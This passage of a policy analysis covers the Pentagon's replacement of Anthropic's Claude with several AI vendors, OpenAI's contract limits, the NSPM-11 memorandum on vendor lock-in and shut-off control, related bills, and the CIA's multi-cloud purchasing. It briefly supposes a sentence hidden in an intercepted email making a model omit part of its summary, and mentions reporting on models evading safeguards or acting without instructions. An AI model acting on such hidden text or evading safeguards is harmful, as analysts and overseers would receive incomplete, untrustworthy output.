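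The announcement also came well before the service was working. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were finalising details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which companies had full authorisation to run on classified networks. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

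Approvals were slow even for unclassified work. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok arrived the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### What the contracts allow

The Pentagon says all eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use". In July Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing else about the terms, and asked whether every company had the same terms. In September The Intercept, a news site that had sued for the contracts, was still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. OpenAI has published part of its own agreement.

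OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two are also Anthropic's limits. Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected.

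OpenAI could accept both because its limits mostly follow existing law and policy. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where none of these requires it. Warren points out in her letter that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

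OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to them would not loosen its restrictions. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the weapons directive's date, but the sentence about human control refers to policy without a date.

The first version of the surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the laws it listed, but did not mention records that companies sell openly, such as location data from phone apps. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including through data bought commercially. This is close to what Anthropic had wanted, but "intentionally" leaves room for incidental collection, in which an agency gathers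 Americans' data while looking for something else.

OpenAI is better able to enforce limits on the use of its model than Anthropic was. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on a model it had delivered. OpenAI runs its model only in the cloud, with its own "safety stack" of filters and other software that checks how people use it. The company says it has "full discretion" over this software and can update it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and the company's safety researchers remain involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

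It also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require a copy on the weapon itself. This barrier is useful but incomplete, because a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a distant model, and a cloud model can pick out targets for people to approve.

OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic over whether the customer complies, although it promised less. This is odd, because the government had called Anthropic's influence over Claude a security risk. Michael worried about "some refusal" during a raid, which OpenAI's filters could also cause. There is no public information on how OpenAI updates these filters on a classified network or whether the Pentagon can reject an update. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the entire "System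 Oversight" section of the amended contract of 27 February.

The Pentagon seems to have worried about refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released by the government called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed agreement omitted it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, and the Pentagon now agrees with OpenAI. Even if the clause appeared only in a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted a supplier whose model would rarely refuse requests.

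### Critics inside and outside OpenAI

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported that Altman had told staff and the public he shared those red lines. His own deal with the Pentagon came within hours and drew criticism from many AI researchers and policy experts, according to Fortune (2026). About 70 OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reported. On 6 March, protesters set up models of killer robots in front of the Capitol.

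OpenAI replied that it had wanted to calm the dispute. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. It also said it opposed the supply-chain risk designation. Altman conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed".

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts some critics' argument that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker or even ineffective, because Hegseth would not have given OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. The published wording partly supports them, but their argument depends on Hegseth having rejected Anthropic over its terms. Lin later ruled that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. If she is right, OpenAI may have obtained terms that the Pentagon would have given Anthropic if it had been less critical in public. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies language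 that he withheld from Anthropic.

Legal experts objected to the wording of OpenAI's agreement. Several thought the Pentagon could probably use the company's technology for mass surveillance without breaking the law, according to an article excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected to the secrecy, arguing that only the full contract, which neither side would release, could prove OpenAI's claims.

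The four contracts of July 2025 have the companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon, according to documents that came out in September. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. OpenAI answered that its tools block uses that cross its red lines and that the signed agreement contains the same restrictions. Its answer did not address Khlaaf's concern about who checks the company's claims.

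### Does competition wear down the limits?

One prediction is that a government buying from several companies will favour whichever sets the fewest limits, leading the others to loosen theirs. Warren's letter quotes a New York Times report that some officials hoped the May agreements would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations" about allowing any lawful use. The Pentagon rewarded eight companies that accepted its standard and excluded Anthropic, which had the firmest limits.

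However, AI companies had been loosening their limits on military use before this contest. OpenAI's terms of service banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A large, insistent customer can probably get companies to loosen their limits even when it deals with them one at a time, although it can insist more easily when it has alternatives.

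The events of March are the best evidence against the prediction that the limits will erode. OpenAI obtained a stricter surveillance clause from the Pentagon three days after signing. Competition for staff and public trust was also pushing the company towards tighter limits. This pressure depended on people being able to read the contract's wording. Limits are more likely to erode where outsiders cannot see the terms, as with Google's and xAI's agreements.

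The opposite prediction is that the leading companies will all set similar limits, so adding vendors would protect the Pentagon against an outage or a quarrel but would not free it from the limits. OpenAI says its red lines are "generally shared by several other frontier labs". However, there is little evidence about the other vendors' terms. xAI's and Google's agreements may contain limits as strict as OpenAI's, or none.

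Whether a company's limits apply may also depend on which vendor supplies the model. TechRadar reports that in 2023, while OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, the Pentagon could use them through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI's policies did not cover. A buyer might therefore avoid some restrictions by getting the same model from another vendor, though this would not help if the model itself refused the task.

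On the evidence so far, competition has moved the contracts towards the government's standard without removing the limits. The Pentagon secured the principle that the law determines which uses are allowed, and OpenAI kept the ability to block uses it considers unacceptable.

### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some parts of the military stopped using it sooner. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

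On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That would put Maven's move around July or earlier. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

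The original target was the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude, though the dates suggest a delay of little more than one month. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had warned Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

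Seven months is still much less than the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security estimated in March it would take to certify a replacement. Unusual circumstances helped the Pentagon, including a presidential order, the urgency of a war, and competitors eager to replace Anthropic. OpenAI's amended contract also provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

The replacements' performance is harder to judge. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Sankar's company had carried out the switch and Michael had ordered alternatives, so neither was likely to report a failure. Michael may also have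 been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude.

An anonymous official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of the gap came from the software around the models. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The Pentagon said in May that staff had created hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official may have meant more capable ones. Adding a second or third model to the same portal would not resolve this complaint.

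Kahn welcomed the wider choice partly because, she told DefenseScoop, users who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems fail in different ways. For intelligence analysts, who have to know when to distrust a source, that may matter as much as protection against losing a supplier.

### Which lessons apply to the CIA

The CIA was probably using Claude too, if Jack Poulson, who reports on military technology contracts, is right that Anthropic has worked with the agency since at least late 2023. But the CIA could not automatically use the Pentagon's replacements. OpenAI said in March that its agreement with the Pentagon did not cover even the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. The CIA would need one as well, and would have to approve the model for its own networks.

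The seven-month record is also a poor guide to what happens when an agency suddenly loses a model, because the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran while engineers prepared the alternatives. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 at a week's notice or less, and an agency in that position has to work without a model until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon's experience is better evidence of how early the CIA needs to start preparing alternatives.

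Adding vendors gives more outsiders access to secrets, which matters more to a spy agency than to most buyers. The 2025 contracts allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and OpenAI's engineers work alongside their customers. If the CIA made similar arrangements with three companies instead of one, it would have to vet three sets of outsiders, and its secrets could leak from any of the three companies.

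The CIA spies mainly on foreigners, so a surveillance limit like OpenAI's would rarely affect it. The agency's data will include some Americans' records, but the ban on "intentional" surveillance seems to allow that.

Secrecy makes AI companies more likely to give up limits on the use of their models at the CIA than at the Pentagon. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause after outsiders read and criticised the first version, and The Intercept had to sue to get heavily redacted contracts from the Pentagon. Few people outside the CIA will see what its vendors agreed to, so a company that gave up a limit there would face little of the pressure that OpenAI faced in March.

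## The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, eight weeks after Ellis's speech, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems. Until then, nothing had obliged the CIA to follow the Pentagon, which had signed up eight companies. The memorandum gives orders to the CIA's director. Agencies must bring in models from several vendors, ensure that no vendor can shut a system off, and end contracts with companies that keep acting against these policies.

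Trump can use a memorandum to instruct agencies but not companies, so this one affects vendors mainly through their contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the memorandum's policies would become contract requirements.

### What agencies have to do

In section 1, Trump accused earlier administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The White House's *Fact Sheet* blamed National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024 and NSPM-11 replaced. It gave no example of how Biden's memorandum had caused the problem. Defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude under Biden, but Trump's officials signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and he had been president for more than a year when they became alarmed by the Pentagon's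 reliance on a single model.

Under section 2(b), agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI technology from "diverse suppliers across the private sector, large and small". If a commercial product does not suit a mission or is not secure enough, they may customise it or build their own, and they should share the result with other agencies where possible.

In-house development is thus a fallback, but Toh and Mullins would give it a larger role. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, above all the data systems that models learn from, and to accept the upfront cost. They point out that from the late 1970s the Pentagon handed more and more technology development to private firms, expecting competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. After the Cold War the defence industry merged into a handful of dominant companies, and costs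 did not fall. If an agency starts with five AI vendors, mergers may likewise leave it with two.

Section 4(a) contains the main instruction on purchasing. It gave the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI, who oversees the intelligence agencies) and the heads of agencies with intelligence units 120 days to revise their procurement. The goal is "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", so that officials do not have to use weaker tools than the public has.

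Section 4(a) requires agencies to revise a process, but an agency could comply without becoming much less dependent on a single company. The section sets no minimum number of vendors and does not require a second model for the same job.

Two less prominent instructions might do more to make switching easier. Section 4(f) orders exchanges through which agencies can share models and data across their separate secure networks, and section 5(f) orders standard methods for testing AI. If the NSA had already tested a model by a method the CIA trusted, the CIA would have less testing to repeat before using it.

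### Ways to prevent a shut-off

Section 2(c) contains the most demanding rule, which Nguyen summarises as "no kill switches". Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that their people depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The sentence is badly drafted. The requirement for approval may apply only to modifications, in which case companies must not have the ability to disable a system, even with approval. That would rule out most cloud services, because whoever runs the computers can turn them off. The fact sheet has the more workable reading, in which a company needs approval to disable, degrade or modify a system. The memorandum also lets agencies meet the rule through "contractual clauses or other means", although a clause can only forbid a company to use a capability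 and the company would still have it.

A contract clause is the cheapest way to comply. The vendor keeps running the model and can send updates and safety fixes as soon as they are ready. But if the vendor breaks its promise during an operation, the agency can only end the contract or sue, and neither restores the model immediately. A clause also binds only those who sign it, so an agency that gets a model through a cloud company and a contractor needs the promise from both of them as well as from the model's maker. A vendor that may never suspend service has little means of enforcing its usage policy. Some vendors will charge for the clause or decline the work, though Google and Amazon reportedly accepted a similar ban on suspending service in their contract with Israel.

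A copy of the model on the government's own machines gives firmer protection, because the vendor can't reach it to switch it off. The agency has to pay for chips and for staff to run them, and it must test and install each update. Safety fixes may also come later. A vendor that runs its own model can see when users find a way around the safeguards, but on a classified network the agency's staff have to notice the fault and describe it to the vendor without revealing secrets. The vendor must also trust the government to guard the model's weights, which are probably its most valuable property.

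A classified copy may run in a commercial company's accredited cloud instead of on government machines. In that case, the company can still interrupt it. Section 4(b) orders a plan for high-security computing centres, which would help, but building them depends on money from Congress.

The agency can also freeze a version, using the model it has approved until it approves the next one. This protects analysts from a vendor's unannounced changes, but the frozen model soon falls behind. Emil Michael told reporters in September that the leading company in AI changes every month and "maybe every week", as Vincent reported. A frozen model also keeps its security flaws. Suppose researchers discover that a sentence hidden in an intercepted email can make the model omit part of its summary. The vendor's commercial customers might have a fix the same day, while the agency's analysts would keep using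 the vulnerable version until officials had tested the new one.

Much therefore depends on which changes count as material, a word the memorandum does not define. If officials have to approve every adjustment to a filter, fixes will be slow. If the vendor decides which adjustments are minor, it regains some of the control Trump wanted to remove.

The best arrangement probably combines a copy the agency controls, an old version that stays in service while staff test the new one, and a contract that obliges the vendor to keep repairing both. This is expensive for the vendor, which would have to maintain a model it may have retired everywhere else. A small company might not manage it at all, so the arrangement could conflict with the wish for suppliers "large and small".

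Oddly, the rule also implies that Anthropic, which the Pentagon expelled, had complied better than OpenAI, which replaced it. Anthropic could not reach the models it had delivered, whereas OpenAI's terms are hard to reconcile with section 2(c) unless the company has since March given up its control over the safety software around its model.

Even full compliance would leave an agency with two problems. First, a private copy of a model refuses whatever the original refused. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring AI to be steerable, defined as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system", but an agency would need the vendor's help or its own specialists to retrain a model that refuses legitimate work. Second, the rule covers companies and adversaries but not the government, so nobody broke it when parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later that month.

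### Adding vendors and expelling them

Section 3(b) requires officials to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. The defence secretary gives the order for military systems, the DNI for intelligence systems, and agency heads for other national security systems they control. The DNI could therefore order the CIA to drop a supplier even if CIA officers were satisfied with it.

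The rule also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to an AI company that supplies a model through Palantir. Officials may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to do what it promised, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A vendor that complies with a contract containing limits has not defaulted on it, so officials would naturally terminate for convenience. The memorandum provides no warning or hearing for the company, and section 7 creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

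The memorandum is less clear about what conduct the rule covers. An introduction to the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz described the rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The White House probably had such companies in mind, given the dispute with Anthropic that spring. But NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", which Hegseth made Pentagon policy in January. Its closest language is the ban on companies being able to "prevent use of" a system. A vendor's lawyer could argue that a clause against domestic surveillance rules out only one purpose and does not prevent use of the system, and that the agency agreed to the clause. The memorandum therefore does not plainly adopt Ellis's position that the law alone should limit the CIA's use of AI.

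If officials do apply the rule to usage policies, it works against section 4(a). OpenAI says several other laboratories share its red lines. If that is true and officials treat every limit as grounds for termination, they could end up with no leading vendor. If they tolerate OpenAI's limits but punish Anthropic for its own, vendors will have trouble working out what the rule forbids.

The case for expelling such companies is that a backup vendor is useful only if it works when needed, and one that objects to the mission could refuse the work in a crisis. The threat of termination also gives the government leverage, since a company with a large contract will hesitate to add a restriction.

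But a company that rules out two uses can still be a good backup for everything else. If an analyst loses the usual translation model, it doesn't help that the government has expelled a second vendor over autonomous weapons. Officials could record which tasks each vendor will not do and have another model ready for those. This would take more planning than a blanket rule but would keep more models available. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

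Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. An agency head must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. A waiver could cover an arrangement like the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos models. But a year is short for a tool that analysts build their work around, and the text leaves it unclear whether an agency can renew a waiver, so an agency relying on one would have to start preparing a replacement for the tool on the first day.

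### The arguments over the memorandum

The administration argues that people who defend the country should have the best AI available and be able to rely on it when it matters. It also presents the memorandum as a protection for civil liberties, because section 2(d) forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for complying. Some outsiders welcomed the memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco singled out for praise the plan to bring in models from several vendors faster.

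Nguyen broadly favours the memorandum because he thinks it gives the government penalties and several rival companies to choose from, but also things to offer. Besides awarding contracts, agencies are to help companies protect their models from theft. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that this protection extends to the data centres that run the models. Under section 4(c), the help can include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and assistance with vetting staff. Regardless of its view of Hegseth, a company worried about Chinese spies has good reason to want this help.

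Nguyen thinks the weak point is that the executive branch would be setting its own limits. He wants Congress to put the main parts into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the coming rules on autonomous weapons, and funding for independent testing. Recent history supports him, since Biden's memorandum lasted less than twenty months before Trump revoked it, and a future president could revoke NSPM-11 as easily. A vendor deciding whether to drop its own limits would have more reason to trust a statute than a policy that may be revoked before the contract ends.

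Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum and likes its emphasis on human responsibility, which people in both parties have long supported. But he questions whether the administration will carry it out. He argues that a promise of accountability means less from a White House that has spent eighteen months acting as though executive power had no limits. There is also evidence of a gap between the Pentagon's policies and its practice that has little to do with Trump. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding in October that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

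In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights as "lip service" and says they don't tell agencies how to protect those rights. Biden's policy came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. NSPM-11 revoked that framework and put no comparable list in its place.

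EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens in the United States too. The wording cannot change the law, which section 7 requires agencies to follow, but it could mislead an official who uses the memorandum as a guide.

The loss of the framework is the more important objection. Section 3(c) orders a new policy on how agencies govern AI, which might restore some of what Trump removed. EPIC was writing four days after the signing, too early to know whether it would. But if the government weakens its own restrictions, a cautious vendor has more reason to insist on restrictions in the contract. The administration might have had less trouble with usage policies if it had kept a clear list of banned uses that vendors could read.

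Senator Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its agreements with the eight companies. If Congress cannot see the contracts, it can't tell whether they contain the protection Trump ordered against a shut-off, or whether the vendors kept any limits. The memorandum requires agencies to report waivers to the White House but not to Congress.

### The September and October deadlines

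Trump set two main deadlines, 90 and 120 days after he signed.

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
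| 3 September | Plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
| 3 October | Revise procurement to bring in several vendors quickly | Defence secretary, DNI and heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of models and data between agencies | DNI, defence and energy secretaries, and NSA director |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defence secretary (through the NSA) and DNI |

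There is little public evidence of what the agencies delivered by either date. They may still have met the deadlines, since the annex is secret, the procurement reviews are internal, and the testing methods go to White House officials before any publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the CIA has changed how it buys AI because of the memorandum.

The Pentagon did issue guidance on buying AI on 20 October, 17 days after the second deadline. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the guidance was meant to carry out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. The guidance supplies standard wording for tenders and contracts, and requires buyers to get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies.

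This guidance conflicts with the aim of bringing in vendors quickly, because each new vendor has more to document. According to an attachment, companies further from the original developer generally have less information to provide. A contractor that resells another company's model may therefore have trouble proving that the model is neutral, which favours buying directly from the few companies that make their own. However, the standard wording should save each office from writing its own, and the Pentagon's branches may adapt it to the risk of each purchase.

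The White House has meanwhile reorganised the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies responsible for the September policy. GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* reports that another memorandum, NSPM-12, restructured the committee for the first time in more than 35 years. The memorandum also made a common set of federal cybersecurity standards the minimum for all national security systems, which raises the requirements for contractors. Common standards could eventually help a vendor approved by one agency win approval from others, but a start-up trying to sell its first model to the CIA would have to do the extra work before it saw that benefit.

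The autonomous weapons directive matters to vendors because OpenAI has tied one of its own limits to Pentagon policy. A looser directive might therefore loosen that limit, though OpenAI denies this. In July, Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a revision settled the definition, companies would at least know what they were agreeing to.

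### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress also wanted faster access to AI and were working on similar rules before Trump signed NSPM-11. A subcommittee text from May of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon's AI office to create a framework for bringing in, approving and deploying AI models quickly. It would also require an update of the weapons directive, with requirements for testing and human involvement, and a programme for reporting AI failures. The full committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, the day before Trump signed the memorandum.

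Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the House had passed its version by mid-October and the Senate's had come out of committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

Some of the purchasing provisions could affect lock-in more directly than the memorandum does. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate bills. Both would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, which would allow it to use and modify what a contractor delivers for government purposes, and to let other contractors work on it for those purposes. An agency with such rights over the software around a model could hire a competitor to connect a different one. The House version covers all software under a contract unless the contractor proves otherwise. The Senate version applies only to noncommercial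 products, so it would probably exclude frontier models, which are commercial. The House bill would also create digital repositories for the designs of systems with replaceable parts, so that engineers replacing a component would know where to find its documentation.

Industry opposes the default. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) argues that the Pentagon can already negotiate and pay for extra rights, and that contractors should not have to prove their claim to their own technology by "clear and convincing evidence". The Chamber represents the companies that would lose under the default, but its objection is reasonable for AI, because a laboratory that spent its own money on a model may refuse a contract that puts its ownership in doubt, leaving the agency with one fewer vendor.

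The Senate's restrictions on share buybacks and dividends could have the same effect. The Chamber says they would apply broadly to companies with Pentagon procurement contracts and might drive some out of defence work. Field says the Pentagon would act only after a company had failed to carry out a plan to improve, so the threat is smaller than the Chamber's letter implies. Still, a military AI contract is worth very little to Google or Microsoft compared with the freedom to return money to shareholders, and either could decide against the work.

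A separate Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its current vendors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want reports from AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would disclose who has access to their models' weights, any sabotage or unauthorised access, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as stolen weights and seven days to report a serious flaw. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

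Such reports would help officials apply NSPM-11's approval rule by telling them about the changes they must approve or reject. They would also show the Pentagon if two of its vendors shared a weakness. The $100 million threshold spares small companies the paperwork but leaves the Pentagon less informed about these suppliers, which it already knows least.

The defence bill's purchasing rules and the Banks–Gillibrand proposal are written for the Pentagon, not the CIA. Nguyen wanted Congress to use the intelligence legislation as well. Unless it does, the CIA's obligation to bring in several vendors will depend on a memorandum that the next president can withdraw.

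## How the CIA buys technology

The CIA had already tried to stop depending on one technology company before NSPM-11 told it to bring in AI models from several vendors. In 2013 it bought cloud computing (rented storage and processing power) from Amazon alone. In 2020 it awarded the successor contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. More is public about that change than about the CIA's purchases of frontier models.

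### From one cloud company to five

Amazon's 2013 cloud contract with the CIA was worth $600 million, according to Cornillie's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*. Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) reports that it covered data up to top secret and also served other agencies, including the NSA and the FBI. In 2018 the chief information officer for the intelligence agencies made it official policy to use a variety of clouds and put the CIA in charge of buying them for all the agencies.

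The agency gave its reasons in a questionnaire for companies, the CIA's *IC C2E Market Survey* (2019). It wanted more access to innovation and fewer of "the disadvantages associated with using a single cloud service provider", which it did not list. A draft of the new contract, the CIA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020), adds that each company invests in different technology and the government would gain from all of them. Neither document suggests that Amazon had tried to limit what the agencies did. John Sherman, then the chief information officer, denied that the change was a "repudiation" of the Amazon contract, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence CIO confirms plans for C2E multi-cloud procurement, defends JEDI* (2019).

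Cornillie suggested two further reasons. New software had made it easier to manage several clouds at once, and sharing the contract might avoid the lawsuits that had held up JEDI, the Pentagon's plan to give $10 billion of cloud work to one company. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and, like the CIA, chose several suppliers.

The CIA made the awards in November 2020. Washington Technology reported in *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) that the five companies would compete for 15 years to serve all 17 intelligence agencies of the time. The CIA had valued the work at "tens of billions" of dollars.

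### How the five compete for work

Winning a place on the contract did not guarantee a company any work. When an intelligence agency needs something, it issues a task order describing the job, and the companies bid for it. Hudson Institute's *The Mission-Ready Cloud* favoured this arrangement because the people in charge of a mission could pick the provider that suited it and the companies would have to keep competing. But once a company wins a task order, the agency may depend on it alone for that job.

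These details come from the February 2020 draft, because the CIA has not released the final contract. A bidder needed at least $250 million in annual revenue from renting out basic computing and at least 100,000 virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) running at once. That would exclude most start-ups and any AI laboratory that does not run a large public cloud. Such a laboratory would have to sell to the CIA under a separate contract or through a cloud company, as Anthropic did when it supplied Claude to defence and intelligence customers through Amazon and Palantir. The CIA could therefore have five cloud suppliers and still get all its frontier models from one laboratory.

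The draft also set out how a company would "ascend" from unclassified work to secret and top secret work. Before its security assessment could begin, the company had to win an optional part of the contract and then a task order to set up an office for the security work. The CIA expected to offer these orders about once a year and could give them to one company or several, depending partly on its staff and money. An industry briefing by the CIA (2019) had set targets for how soon a provider should have a basic service running: 30 days for unclassified work, 180 for secret and 270 for top secret.

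On the day of the awards, only Amazon could hold top secret data, and Microsoft was closest to joining it. If the agencies had lost Amazon's service that week, none of the other four companies could have taken over their most sensitive work. The Pentagon was in much the same position with Claude in February 2026.

FedScoop's *Under C2E, IC's top challenge is turning cloud competitors into partners* reported in 2021, months after the awards, that the five companies were still working towards a basic service under the new contract. The CIA probably has more providers to choose from now. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, although that does not show which of them the CIA has approved for its own top secret data.

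### Did the work become easier to move?

The CIA knew that having several suppliers would help little if work got stuck with one of them. FCW's *CIA plans multibillion cloud buy for intelligence community* (2019) reported that the agency stressed at its 2019 briefing that customers must be able to move data and applications off a provider's machines. The agency also asked the companies which contract terms would best ensure that customers could move data between providers. The 2020 draft obliged each provider to help customers leave when a contract ended or a mission required it.

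However, the agency's definition of "portability" weakened between the two documents. In 2019 it meant being able to move data to another cloud and run there "at an acceptable cost". The 2020 draft left out the cost condition, so a system could count as portable even if moving it took years and used up an agency's budget. Switching costs keep most customers with a supplier, so the omission was important unless the CIA restored the condition in the final contract or dealt with it elsewhere.

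The draft did remove one smaller obstacle by letting agencies bring software licences they already owned, so they would not have to buy a program again when they moved it to another cloud. An agency could use the same rule for an AI model, but only if its maker also offered the model on the second cloud.

Michael Waschull, the acting chief information officer for the intelligence agencies in 2021, thought the main difficulty was commercial. He told FedScoop that the plan would work "if and only if" he could get five competitors to cooperate. They had little reason to, because customers can more easily leave a company whose service works well with a rival's. Waschull wanted to reward cooperation more than low prices, and hoped to copy the Missile Defense Agency, where rival weapons makers work as one team.

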